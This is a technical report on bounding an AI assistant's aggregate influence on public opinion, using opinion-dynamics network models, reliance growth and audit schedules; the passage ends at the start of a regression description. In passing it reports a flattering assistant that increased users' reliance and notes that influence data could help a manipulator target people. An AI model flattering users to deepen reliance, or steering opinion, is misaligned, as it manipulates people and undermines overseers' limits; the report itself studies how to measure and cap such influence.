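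The assumption that the assistant has no outside evidence may matter most. Real assistants can draw on rent statistics and published research as well as popular opinion. Suppose that 5% of what the assistant learns at each refresh comes from a source that never changes, and the other 95% comes from people. With no anchoring, everyone eventually adopts the source's position, whatever the training weights or the network. This holds whether the source is sound research or a developer's political preference. At β = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, people who all start with the same opinion get halfway to the source's position in a little under 100 rounds. If the source is sound research, the learning gap matters little in the end, because the whole town arrives at the truth.

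Language models may well carry such a fixed component. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) reports simulations in which language models exchanged opinions over a network. The models usually reached consensus, but the position they settled on depended on the subject and their own biases, and little on their starting positions, contrary to DeGroot averaging. Because the agents were all language models, the simulations don't test how people update their opinions, but they cast doubt on the idea that a model fed a population's opinions will return their weighted average.

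## Writing down a limit weighted by each user's position in the network

A limit is easier to write for an assistant whose answer stays the same whatever its users think than for one that learns from them. Once opinions have settled, the updating rule for a fixed answer reads:

x_i = λ_i s_i + β_i a + (1 − λ_i − β_i) Σ_j W_ij x_j

Here s_i is person i's initial opinion, written x_i(0) earlier, and a is the assistant's answer. In network theory, the assistant is a stubborn agent, one that influences others but never changes its own opinion. The method comes from published work on stubborn agents and on the Friedkin–Johnsen rule. The formulas for the assistant, the proofs and the numerical examples in this section are this report's own unless the text names a source.

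### Total influence as a formula

Suppose the assistant's answer rises by one point. Person i moves by β_i directly, plus a share of however far each contact has moved. That share is C_ij = (1 − λ_i − β_i) W_ij, or C = diag(1 − λ − β) W in matrix form. The total influences h_i therefore satisfy h = β + Ch, which gives

h = (I − C)⁻¹ β

The inverse is the sum I + C + C² + …, so h = β + Cβ + C²β + …, where β is direct influence, Cβ is influence relayed through one contact, C²β is influence relayed through two, and so on. The sum is finite if everyone gives some weight to an initial opinion or to the assistant, or listens through some chain of contacts to a person who does. *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* (2018) makes a similar assumption, that everyone is within reach of some stubborn agent.

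Friedkin and Johnsen calculated the same kind of total for groups without an assistant. Each entry in their matrix V is the direct and indirect effect of one member's initial opinion on another's final opinion, and each row sums to 1. The assistant adds a column to that matrix, and any weight in that column reduces the weight on members' initial opinions by the same amount.

Ghaderi and Srikant (2012), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, proved a result that, adapted to the assistant, gives h_i a concrete meaning. If we ask person i where her view came from, she names her own initial opinion with probability λ_i, the assistant with probability β_i, and otherwise a contact chosen according to her attention weights. We then ask that contact the same question, and continue until someone names an initial opinion or the assistant. h_i is the probability that this trail ends at the assistant.

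The population average of h_i is

H = Σ_j c_j β_j, with c_j = (1/n) Σ_i [(I − C)⁻¹]_ij

The centrality c_j is how far average opinion moves for each point by which something pushes person j's opinion in every round. (The centralities in the earlier Friedkin–Johnsen example were λ_j c_j, the share of person j's initial opinion in the final average.) The limit is then

H ≤ B

If H stays within B and the developer changes the answer by δ points, average opinion moves by at most Bδ points.

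H is closely related to what Rossi and Frasca (2016) call harmonic influence in *The harmonic influence in social networks and its distributed computation*. They fix one leader's opinion at 1 and an outside influence at 0, then add up everyone's final opinions. If the assistant is the leader and people's initial opinions are the outside influence, this total equals 1 + nH.

When all users have the same λ and β, every h_i equals β / (β + λ) in any network. The amplification factor for AI-edited posts is a special case of this expression.

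### One hub and four leaves

Consider five people in a star. Four of them, the leaves, hear only the fifth, the hub, and the hub hears all four equally. Everyone has an anchoring weight of 0.2. If only the hub consults the assistant, with a direct weight of 0.2, she gives the leaves the remaining 0.6, and they give her 0.8:

h_hub = 0.2 + 0.6 h_leaf
h_leaf = 0.8 h_hub

The solution is h_hub = 0.385 and h_leaf = 0.308, so H is (0.385 + 4 × 0.308) / 5, or about 0.32. The assistant's total influence on the hub is almost twice the weight she gives it directly, because the leaves repeat to her what she told them.

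If one leaf consults the assistant instead, with the same direct weight, H is only 0.12. The table gives the results for other patterns of use, with a direct weight of 0.2 for everyone who consults it.

| Who consults | h, hub | h, leaf who consults | h, leaf who does not | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub only | 0.38 | – | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| One leaf | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Two leaves | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
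| Three leaves | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Four leaves | 0.31 | 0.38 | – | 0.37 |
| Everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |

A limit of B = 0.25 would allow two leaves to use the assistant, but not three leaves or the hub alone. A limit on the number of users, or on their average direct weight, could not allow the two leaves while excluding the hub.

Counting contacts is a poor substitute for calculating c. *Message passing optimization of Harmonic Influence Centrality* (2013) explains that standard measures based on contacts treat stubborn people like everyone else. If the leaves had anchoring weights of 0.95 and the hub had none, each leaf's centrality before anyone used the assistant would be 0.263 and the hub's would be 0.253. The hub has four times as many contacts as a leaf, but few people would change their opinions because of anything she said.

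The centralities also depend on β, since attention that goes to the assistant no longer goes to peers. The hub's centrality is 2.33 when nobody uses the assistant, 1.62 when she alone gives it a weight of 0.2, and 1.06 when everyone does. If she alone uses it, an auditor who multiplied her original centrality by her direct weight would get 0.47 instead of 0.32. Raising any β_i can only shrink the entries of C and therefore every c_j, so centralities from before the assistant's arrival give a valid upper bound on H, though sometimes a very loose one.

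Tumu, Vasile and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Social Influence*, studied the same dependence from the persuader's side. Their players hold fixed opinions and divide a limited budget of influence among the members of a network. The weight a player gains with a member reduces the weight that member gives to peers. In simulated networks of 100 people, their method spread a player's budget evenly over most people and gave more only to those in the top tenth by centrality. A persuader who followed this strategy could stay within a cap on average direct weight and still gain more influence than one would expect from that average.

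### A bound that needs no network data

Nobody has a full influence matrix for a city, so a bound that holds for every possible W would be useful. Suppose every direct weight is at most b and every anchoring weight is at least l, with l above zero. Then every h_i is at most

b / (b + l)

For the proof, let M be the largest total influence in the population and let person i be someone who has it. None of her contacts has a total influence above M, so neither does their weighted average. Therefore

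M ≤ β_i + (1 − λ_i − β_i) M

Moving the M terms to one side gives M ≤ β_i / (β_i + λ_i). This fraction rises with β_i and falls with λ_i, so it can't exceed b / (b + l).

With b = 0.1 and l = 0.3, the bound is 0.25. Each person on the trail of questions is at least three times as likely to name her own initial opinion as to name the assistant, so the trail ends at the assistant at most a quarter of the time. This is the smallest bound that b and l alone can give, because a population in which everyone has exactly those weights reaches it.

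The same argument works round by round. If nobody's opinion has shifted by more than the bound so far, nobody's will have after the next round either. The bound therefore holds in the short run as well as the long run. It also holds if W changes from round to round, as long as the answer does not affect how W changes.

Capping each person's ratio β_i / (β_i + λ_i) is usually better than capping b and l separately. In Ghaderi and Srikant's version of the model, people balance disagreement with each contact against departure from their own initial opinion. If the initial opinion and the assistant each count as much as one contact, someone with two contacts gives the initial opinion and the assistant a quarter of the weight each, and someone with 20 contacts gives them 1/22 each. Both people have a ratio of 0.5, so no h_i can exceed 0.5. Separate caps would combine the first person's b of 0.25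 with the second person's l of 0.045, giving a bound of 0.85.

A few unusual people can make the network-free bound loose. *Effects of Stubbornness on Opinion Dynamics* (2022) examines populations in which stubbornness varies from person to person. In the star, suppose everyone has a direct weight of 0.1, one leaf has an anchoring weight of 0.05 and the others have 0.4. That one leaf raises the bound to 0.67, although the assistant's actual total influence on that user is only 0.28, and H is 0.22.

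Population averages improve matters. If M is the highest ratio β_i / (β_i + λ_i) and a bar denotes an average over everyone, then

H ≤ β̄ + (1 − λ̄ − β̄) M

For the star with one weakly anchored leaf, this gives 0.48 instead of 0.67. It is also the exact worst case over all networks with those weights, which occurs when everyone's attention to peers goes to the person with the highest ratio, who listens only to herself.

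### When nobody keeps an initial opinion

As l approaches zero, the bound b / (b + l) approaches 1. When b = 0.1, the bound is 0.5 for l = 0.1, 0.67 for l = 0.05 and 0.91 for l = 0.01. Capping direct weight alone therefore does not limit the assistant's long-run influence.

This reflects how the model behaves, not just slack in the proof. In the earlier examples, people without anchors ended up at a fixed answer, which agrees with general results in Ghaderi and Srikant and in *Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents* (2016). If nobody in a connected network has an anchor and a single person gives the assistant a weight of 0.001, H is 1.

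Ghaderi and Srikant measure how soon this happens by a convergence time, which is roughly the number of rounds the remaining gap takes to shrink by about two thirds. With one fully stubborn agent among n people who all hear one another, it lies between n − 1 and 2(n − 1) rounds. On a ring, where everyone hears only two neighbours, it can grow with the square of n. If a thousand people all hear one another and talk once a week, a thousand rounds would take about 19 years. A long-run figure of 1 is therefore less alarming when only one person in a large population listens to the assistant than when everybody does.

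Anchored populations settle much faster. If each person's anchoring weight and direct weight add up to at least 0.4, the remaining gap shrinks by at least 40% each round and is below 1% of its original size after ten rounds.

Other fixed sources can partly substitute for anchoring. People in Tumu and colleagues' model have no anchor, but several players compete for their opinions, so no player wins over the whole population. If everyone gives each of two assistants a weight of 0.1 and has an anchoring weight of 0.3, each assistant has a total influence of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3) = 0.2. If both companies change their answers in the same direction, the combined influence is 0.4. Each company could therefore comply with a limit of 0.25 while the population moved by more than that. Because different companies' models often make the same mistakes, a regulator would want a limit on their combined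 influence too.

### How much network data is worth collecting

The table compares four ways of calculating a limit for the star, again with anchoring weights of 0.2 and direct weights of 0.2 for those who consult.

| Who consults | Exact H | Bound from centralities before the assistant | Bound from average weights | b / (b + l) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub only | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| One leaf | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
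| Four leaves | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Everyone | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last column requires only the highest direct weight and the lowest anchoring weight, and the column before it also requires two averages. The other two columns require W and everyone's weights. Network data makes the biggest difference when a few people on the edge of the network use the assistant, and adds almost nothing when nearly everyone uses it to a similar degree.

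Rossi and Frasca's algorithm calculates influence without putting the whole network in one database. Neighbours exchange messages, and each needs to know only their own connections. The algorithm gives exact results on networks without loops, such as the star. On other networks it settles on an approximation, and in their simulations it became slower and less accurate as the number of loops increased. It also requires attention to be reciprocal in a particular sense, which rules out many relationships between celebrities and their followers.

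Any estimate of W will contain errors, and one large mistake can undermine the limit. An auditor who took the hub for a leaf would calculate H as 0.12 when it was 0.32. Smaller errors do limited damage. Let ε be the largest share of any person's peer attention that the estimate assigns to the wrong contacts, and let r be the largest total weight that anyone gives to peers. If ĥ is the total influence calculated from the estimated network, the error in each person's value is at most

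ε × r / (1 − r) × (ĥ_max − ĥ_min)

Misplaced attention matters only if the contacts who received it differ in total influence from those who should have received it, and the first and last factors limit that difference. The factor r / (1 − r) accounts for the error spreading through further conversations.

With ε = 0.1, the formula's error margin is 0.031 when only the hub consults, so H could be as high as 0.354. When only one leaf consults, the margin is 0.072 because total influence varies more between people, so H could be as high as 0.192. An auditor should add this margin to the formula's value for H before comparing it with B, and use the bound from average weights whenever that is lower.

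*Robust Opinion Maximization* (Theologis, Terzi and colleagues, 2026) describes work on uncertainty in opinion models as surprisingly sparse and presents a method that protects against errors in people's initial opinions. Such errors do not affect H, whose formula does not include s_i, but they do change the presence effect. If people would give the assistant's weight to their peers in its absence, its presence moves person i by at most h_i times the largest gap between its answer and the average that anyone would hear from contacts without it. With an h_i of 0.25 and a largest gap of 30 points, the limit is 7.5 points.

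### Different answers for different users

An assistant may give each user a different answer, for instance because it remembers earlier conversations. If the answer given to person j changes by Δ_j, average opinion changes by Σ_j c_j β_j Δ_j. When no answer changes by more than δ points in either direction, average opinion cannot move by more than δH, and person i's opinion cannot move by more than δh_i. Average opinion moves most when all the answers change by δ in the same direction, so the limit on H already covers personalised answers.

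A test of the average answer can miss a shift in average opinion. Suppose everyone in the star gives the assistant a weight of 0.2, and the developer raises the hub's answer by 10 points and lowers each leaf's by 2.5. The average answer is unchanged, but average opinion rises by 1.4 points because the hub's centrality is 1.06 and each leaf's is 0.36. An auditor therefore has to weight changes in answers by c_jβ_j or limit the largest change that any user sees.

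Estrada, Glendinning and Nugent (2026), in *Speaking of Opinions*, review models in which an outsider tailors influence to each person. They prove that for any starting opinions and any target in the allowed range, some pattern of tailored influence brings everyone to the target. This does not contradict the bound, because people in their model have no anchor. They add that tailoring influence to each person may be impractical, and that an outsider might instead treat everyone with similar opinions alike. Personal AI assistants may make individual tailoring much easier.

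### Protecting the average or the person most affected

In a hypothetical city of a million people, a thousand heavy users have direct weights of 0.6 and anchoring weights of 0.1. Everyone else has an anchoring weight of 0.3 and never asks the assistant. If everyone receives the same total attention, H is at most 0.002, but the assistant's total influence on each heavy user is at least 0.6.

A second limit, on the largest h_i, would protect those users, and b / (b + l) already provides one. But a single person who trusts the assistant completely would then put the developer in breach, even if nobody else is affected. A developer might instead promise that no more than 1% of users have an h_i above a certain level, or set a separate limit on the average within each region or age group. The formula for H works for a group if the average in c_j covers only the group's members, while C still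 covers everybody they might hear from.

In some networks, the two kinds of limit are almost the same. Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010), in *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, prove that in large, "highly fluid" networks, each stubborn agent influences most people almost equally. A network is highly fluid if opinions mix through it quickly compared with how often people hear from a stubborn source. Initial opinions count as stubborn sources here, so a population with anchoring weights of 0.2 or 0.3 is not highly fluid. In their model, people meet in random pairs and opinions keep fluctuating when stubborn agents disagree, so a limit based on H would apply to expected opinions, and actual opinions could temporarily exceed it.

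### How a developer could comply

The most direct method is to change answers less. If H is 0.25 and the developer promises to move average opinion by no more than 1 point, it can change an answer by up to 4 points. The audit of Grok's explanations suggests that the developer controls the size of this change, since a single line of instructions accounted for most of the measured slant. The promise has to cover the total change from a fixed reference answer. Otherwise, ten updates of 4 points each in the same direction would move average opinion by 10 points, even though each update complied.

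A serious drawback of this method is that it can delay corrections. If research showed that the assistant's forecast on rent caps was 20 points too high, the developer would have to correct it in stages or break the promise. An exemption for corrections would solve that problem only if somebody other than the developer decided what counted as a correction.

A second method is to reduce deference, the weight that users give to an answer because the assistant gave it. Solving b / (b + l) ≤ B for b gives

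b ≤ Bl / (1 − B)

With l = 0.3, a limit of 0.25 allows a direct weight β of up to 0.1, and a limit of 0.1 allows only 0.033. A developer cannot set β, because users decide how much to trust an answer. The developer could have the assistant state its uncertainty, present the best opposing argument or decline to give a verdict on questions of values, and then measure whether β fell.

Reducing deference among influential users would lower H the most. In the star with everyone consulting, H falls from 0.50 to 0.37 if the hub stops consulting and to 0.46 if one leaf stops. To reach 0.37 by treating everyone equally, the developer would have to cut all five direct weights from 0.2 to about 0.12. Targeting requires the developer to identify influential users and give them a more guarded assistant, which many people would find objectionable, and a manipulator could use the same data to choose targets.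 A uniform cap avoids these problems, but reaching a given H then requires a larger average cut in direct weight.

A developer could also try to strengthen anchoring, perhaps by asking users to write down their own view before they see an answer. With b at 0.1, raising l from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the bound from 0.25 to 0.20. Theologis and colleagues treat adjusting stubbornness as less intrusive than changing people's opinions or connections. But people with stronger anchors learn less from one another, including from a friend who knows the subject well.

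To estimate what any of these methods costs in accuracy, suppose that everyone starts with the same error, of typical size u, and that the assistant's error has typical size v and is unrelated to theirs. The expected squared error of the final average is

(1 − H)² u² + H² v²

which is lowest at H = u² / (u² + v²). If people are typically wrong by 5 points and the assistant by 10, the best H is 0.2, so a limit of 0.25 costs nothing. If people are typically wrong by 10 and the assistant by 5, the best H is 0.8. A limit of 0.25 would then leave a typical error of 7.6 points instead of 4.5. It therefore makes sense to set B separately for each subject, with a much looser limit for tax deadlines than for forecasts about rent caps.

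Showing users more of the data and reasoning behind each answer might reduce this drawback, because they could then accept the answers with good evidence and reject the rest. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) models the network's amplification of AI errors as proportional to 1 − δ, where δ is the rate of verification, so raising δ from 0.1 to 0.4 would cut amplification by a third.

The linear rule cannot capture this benefit if it uses a single β for correct and wrong answers. With an anchoring weight of 0.3 and direct weights of 0.2 for correct answers and 0.05 for wrong ones, total influence would be 0.40 for correct answers and 0.14 for wrong ones. A neutral limit of 0.25 would prohibit this assistant and allow one with a direct weight of 0.1 for both, although the second assistant spreads more errors and corrects fewer. Evidence can also make a wrong answer more convincing, especially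 to readers who do not check it. A developer who wanted credit for visible evidence would have to measure both weights on questions with known answers.

### Which results depend on the linear rule

The formulas for h and H are exact consequences of the linear rule with fixed weights. The network-free bound requires less. Suppose that changing the answer by one point, with contacts' opinions held fixed, never moves anyone by more than p points. Suppose also that changing all of a person's contacts' opinions by at most one point never moves her by more than r points, with r below 1. By the same argument as before, nobody's long-run shift exceeds

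p / (1 − r)

points for each point of change in the answer. With p = 0.1 and r = 0.6, this is again 0.25. People need not average anything, as long as both caps on their sensitivity hold over the whole range of opinions.

Those caps would not hold if people ignored views too far from their own. Estrada and colleagues describe "bounded confidence" models, in which only opinions within a certain distance have any effect. If a voter at 50 ignores everything more than 20 points away, an answer of 69 affects her but an answer of 75 does not. A small change in the answer can then cause a sudden shift, and a developer who moderated an extreme answer might increase its influence.

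Thresholds would cause a similar problem. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) reports simulations in which language models played 200 people discussing abortion. Adding 5 or 20 AI agents made no detectable difference to opinion, but larger numbers did, and beyond a certain point the new beliefs sustained themselves. Under the linear rule, even the first few agents would have some effect, and an anchored population would return to its previous opinions once they left. If people behaved like the simulated population, a full launch could have a lasting influence even if a small trial had found none.

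Other simulations are closer to the linear rule. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) finds that the Friedkin–Johnsen rule fits most of the tested language models well, with Mistral Large the clearest exception. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), anchored populations absorbed most of the distortion language models introduced into messages, while unanchored populations amplified it and reached a confident but wrong consensus. This matches the role of l in the bound, though results from simulated people are weak evidence about real people.

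The assistant's answer may also change the network. *Opinion evolution in time varying social influence networks* calls a fixed influence network a restrictive assumption of the Friedkin–Johnsen model. The network-free bound still holds if W would have changed in the same way whatever the assistant answered. But if a user drops a friend because the assistant's new answer contradicted him, the answer has also changed whose opinions she hears, and her view could move by more than h_i allows.

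Anchors may not stay fixed either. The rule assumes that people always return to the opinion they held before the assistant arrived. If everyone had a total influence of 0.25 and adopted their settled opinion as a new anchor each year, the assistant's share would be 0.44 after two years and 0.76 after five. The bound would hold within each year but not over the whole period. A limit that relies on anchoring therefore has to include a date by which the developer will measure it again.

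## Limits when reliance on the assistant grows

Anchors are not the only weights that can change after an auditor has measured them. Suppose everyone in a town has an anchoring weight of 0.2 and gives a new assistant a direct weight of 0.05. Everyone's total influence is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.2) = 0.2, which is within a limit of 0.25. Two years later people are used to asking the assistant, and their direct weight has risen to 0.2. Total influence is now 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, twice the limit, although no answer has become more slanted. (The calculations with λ and β in this section do not come from published work.)

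A much smaller rise would have broken the limit, because with this anchoring total influence passes 0.25 once direct weight passes 0.067. Growth in reliance also raises total influence most when reliance is low. Near a direct weight of 0.05, each extra 0.01 adds about 0.03 to total influence, compared with about 0.01 near 0.2.

In this example, people take the extra weight they give the assistant from their contacts. If they took it from their initial opinions instead, anchoring would fall to 0.05 and total influence would reach 0.8.

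### Does reliance grow with use?

Some evidence suggests that reliance on an assistant grows with use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Participants' willingness to take the model's advice rose by about 0.08 standard deviations per session, and they came to see it as more competent and more useful. All the groups talked to a model, so the experiment can't separate growing trust from the effect of answering the same questions five times. After the five days, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts.

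In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that reliance was mostly high from the beginning and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Participants had five conversations with an assistant about questions of science, logic and probability. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, assistants with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time and assistants with a bad record 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the assistant's record made no reliable difference.

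Nobody will see the correct answer on rent caps for ten years, so a voter has little reason to lower the direct weight she gives the assistant on that subject. She may even raise it because the assistant was right about her tax return. In the version of the experiment with feedback, assistants that had been right four times were still persuasive when they argued for a false answer in the fifth conversation.

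A developer can also change how much people rely on an assistant without changing the opinion in any answer. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, some of whom talked to a flattering assistant and some to a neutral one. With the flattering assistant, the gap between people's inclination to ask AI and to ask friends and family for advice was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than with the neutral one. The paper attributes this mainly to people feeling understood, not to their becoming more certain. An audit that compared only the positions taken in answers would miss such a change.

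### Small steps and their total

A gradual rise in direct weight can pass every monthly check. The table continues the example with anchoring of 0.2, but direct weight now rises by 0.01 a month.

| Months since launch | Direct weight | Total influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| 15 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Total influence never rises by more than about 0.03 in a month. A rule that allowed increases of up to 0.04 a month would therefore never stop the growth, even though the total passes 0.25 in the second month. The developer needs to limit the total as well as the monthly increase.

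Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a constraint with both parts, though it applies to a person's preferences and not to the weight she gives the assistant. They compare what her preferences are expected to be under the assistant's actual policy, π, with what they would be under a baseline policy, π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

Here θ_t stands for her preferences at step t, E for an expected value, and d for some measure of distance. The assistant has to satisfy two conditions:

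Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step, and Σ_t Δ(t) ≤ K

K is the budget for cumulative influence. (Kanwal and Tran call it B, the letter used earlier for the limit on H.)

Suppose θ_t measures, from 0 to 100, how strongly the voter wants her city to put tenants' security ahead of new building. Over five weeks, the assistant's policy leaves her 2, 4, 5, 5 and 5 points from where the baseline would have left her. With a cap of 5 and a budget of 20, she is within the cap every week, but the total reaches 21 in the fifth week, which exceeds the budget.

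Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline. A jump from 0 to 5 points in one week would comply, while a drift of 1 point a week would break the cap in the sixth week. The budget counts a shift again every week it lasts, so a permanent shift of 1 point would use up a budget of 20 in 20 weeks. A developer would have to say what period the budget covers. Taking expected values before measuring the distance also hides some influence, because an assistant equally likely to move the voter 10 points up or down would have a Δ of zero.

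The constraint covers one person at a time, so influence relayed through other people largely cancels out of the comparison. In the earlier example with four friends, the voter moved 7.8 points in two rounds, 6 directly and 1.8 through friends who had asked the same assistant. If the baseline is an assistant that tells her 50 instead of 80, switching only her to it leaves her friends' conversations unchanged, so their 1.8 points appear on both sides and the measured gap is 6. The comparison also leaves out her own effect on her friends. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that when many people use a system, the indirect effects "cannot be reduced to individual optimization".

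To include relays, an auditor could switch everyone to the baseline at once. If the two assistants' answers differ by 10 points and people give both the same weight, the long-run gap is 10h_i. In the town above, that is 2 points at launch and 5 points two years later, so the growth in reliance would break a cap of 3 points. The constraint has an advantage here because it applies at every step, not only at launch. But Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the distance measure and both limits open, and somebody would still have to estimate the gap repeatedly.

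*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) shows in theory that a limit verified once at launch need not hold when using the assistant changes how much people rely on it. A developer could allow for growth by verifying the limit at the highest direct weight it expects anyone to reach. The network-free bound b / (b + l) still holds when direct weights change over time, provided none exceeds b and changing the assistant's answer does not change the weights. With b set at 0.2, though, the developer could promise only a limit of 0.5 in a town where the assistant's true influence at launch was 0.2.

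### Does a connected population rely on AI more?

A simulation from August 2026 gives reasons to doubt that reliance spreads through a network the way opinions do and therefore grows faster where people have more contacts. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulated 400 agents over 100 steps, usually with 20 runs for each setting. At each step, an agent faced a task and could solve it alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or use the AI and check the answer. Agents who checked learned how good the answer was, while those who did not got a weaker and overly favourable impression. All agents adjusted their trust accordingly.

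Biswas measured overreliance as unchecked use weighted by how wrong the answer was, with a wrong answer counting as 1 and a partly correct one as 0.5. A score of 0.30 could mean that in 30% of tasks, agents accepted a wrong answer without checking it.

The main comparison used networks whose connections were either random or concentrated on a few hubs, and tested each kind with and without "source tagging". With tagging, agents counted each source once. Without it, they gave well-connected sources too much weight, much as people do when they neglect correlation. Overreliance was 0.30 to 0.31 in all four combinations. Learning from contacts made agents' levels of trust more similar but barely changed the average.

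Averaging explains much of this. If one person's trust in the AI is 0.4, another's is 0.8 and each adopts the average of the two, both end at 0.6 and the average is unchanged. Biswas proves that the average also stays the same in any network where everyone receives equal total attention, and in networks where contacts pass on comparable experiences and their influence is unrelated to what those experiences were.

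Overreliance rose to about 0.51 in all four combinations when Biswas added a feedback effect, in which agents found unchecked use of the AI more attractive after seeing their contacts do it. As this effect increased from zero to its strongest setting, the share of tasks in which agents checked the AI fell from 29% to 0.2%. Some human evidence supports such an effect. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) cites a 2018 experiment in which observing others use AI increased adoption more than learning about its accuracy did.

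Influential agents, or hubs, changed average trust only in some conditions. When agents learned from one another's experiences, giving hubs very high initial trust barely mattered, because everyone kept using the same AI for the same tasks. When agents instead adopted one another's beliefs, average trust was 0.530 with ordinary hubs, 0.549 with trusting hubs and 0.455 with sceptical ones. Sceptical hubs also reduced overreliance from 0.299 to 0.272. Under DeGroot averaging, the initial trust of the most central people has the most influence, as their other initial opinions do.

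These results count against using the number of connections as a proxy for growth in reliance. They do not show that relayed influence is small, since friends can pass on an assistant's opinion without making anyone trust the assistant more. An auditor also cannot convert a rise from 0.30 to 0.51 into a change in β, because someone may check an answer carefully and then give it a lot of weight. Biswas did not fit the model to human data, and kept the network and the AI's quality fixed.

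The simulation also suggests which product changes deserve attention. With a poor AI, hard tasks and moderate feedback, overreliance was 0.49. Making agents' checking visible to their contacts reduced it to zero, while making checking easier helped much less. The comparison is biased towards visibility, because Biswas gave visible checking more than three times the strength of visible unchecked use, and weaker versions reduced overreliance only partly. Reliance rose smoothly as the feedback strengthened, so a developer might not notice the increase without regular measurements.

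### What a renewable guarantee would specify

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) already requires very large platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that the service must also undergo a yearly outside audit and give approved researchers access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that these duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which only some of its users use.

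The EU's separate code of practice for AI models also ties its checks to product changes. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must go through the code's risk process before major decisions such as releasing a new model or significantly updating an existing one. Reliance can double without either event. A yearly assessment could pick up the growth, but only if the assessor looked for it. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) reviews the first three rounds of assessments under the Digital Services Act and finds them unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability.

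A guarantee about aggregate influence would need triggers based on users' behaviour as well as on the product. The schedule below is one possibility, not an existing standard.

| What to monitor | How often | What triggers a new check |
|---|---|---|
| Direct weight, by subject and group of users | Monthly, in a small sample | A rise that uses half the room left under the limit |
| Anchoring weight | Twice a year | A fall large enough to put the limit in doubt |
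| Who uses the assistant, and their network positions | Every three months | Growing use among influential people |
| Answers, compared with a fixed reference | At every change to the model or its instructions | A larger difference than the guarantee allows |
| Tone, memory, and how visible other people's use is | Before every new feature | Any change likely to alter reliance |

Usage logs can help with the third row and are more reliable than asking people how often they use the assistant. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) found in user-donated data that people underestimate how much they consult language models on subjective personal questions. Logs cannot replace the first row, because someone may ask an assistant every day and ignore most of what it says.

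The right interval depends on how fast reliance could grow. If b* is the highest direct weight the limit allows, β̂ the latest measurement, e its margin of error and g the fastest plausible monthly rise, the next check is due within

(b* − β̂ − e) / g

months. In the town at launch, b* is 0.067 and β̂ is 0.05. With a margin of error of 0.005, a rise of 0.001 a month leaves about a year, but a rise of 0.01 a month leaves only about five weeks. The formula assumes stable anchoring. If anchoring fell from 0.2 to 0.15, total influence would reach 0.25 with no change in direct weight at all.

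The guarantee also has to cover what the developer does between a trigger and the result of the new check. In the earlier example, the developer promised to move average opinion by no more than 1 point, which allowed an answer 4 points from the reference. If direct weight may have risen to 0.1, H could be 0.33 and the same answer could be moving opinion by 1.3 points. To keep its promise until the check is finished, the developer would have to move the answer to within 3 points of the reference.

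## Tracing direct and relayed influence among language-model agents

From monthly samples of direct weight, a developer could learn that users were relying more on its assistant, but not how much of its influence reached them through other people. To measure that, an auditor has to know who saw each message and where the message came from. Conversations at work or over dinner leave no such record. Researchers can get a complete record by simulating the people with language models, as a team from UCLA and Salesforce did in *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026).

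The team took five networks of 18 to 42 accounts from Twitter, kept only the pattern of who followed whom, and had a language model play every member. In each run, one agent, the persuader, argued for one of 55 policy statements, such as "Voting should be mandatory in national elections." In half the runs, a second persuader argued the opposite. Persuaders never changed their opinions, so they were stubborn agents like the assistant in the earlier formulas. Unlike an assistant, they posted publicly and had instructions to persuade. The team used four models and ran each combination twice, for a total of 4,400 runs of ten rounds each.

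### How the log separates the two channels

In each round, the persuaders posted first. The other agents then read a feed of up to ten posts with recent replies, and could post, comment, repost or like. They all worked from the same snapshot of the network, so a message could not pass through two of them in one round.

For every item in a feed, the simulator logged the author, the reader, the route and the persuader it came from, if any. An exposure was direct if the persuader had written the item, and relayed if the persuader's content came through another agent whose belief was on that persuader's side at the time.

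After each round, every agent answered a seven-point question that ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers used the probability p_k that the model gave to each option k, and not just the option it chose:

b = Σ_k p_k (k − 1) / 6

An agent split evenly between "neutral" and "lean to agree" has a belief of 0.58, or 58 on a scale from 0 to 100. This measure detected shifts that the agents rarely revealed in their posts. They stated a reversal of opinion in only 0.18% of their messages and a softening in 12.4%.

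The researchers then fitted a regression to each agent's change in belief in each round:

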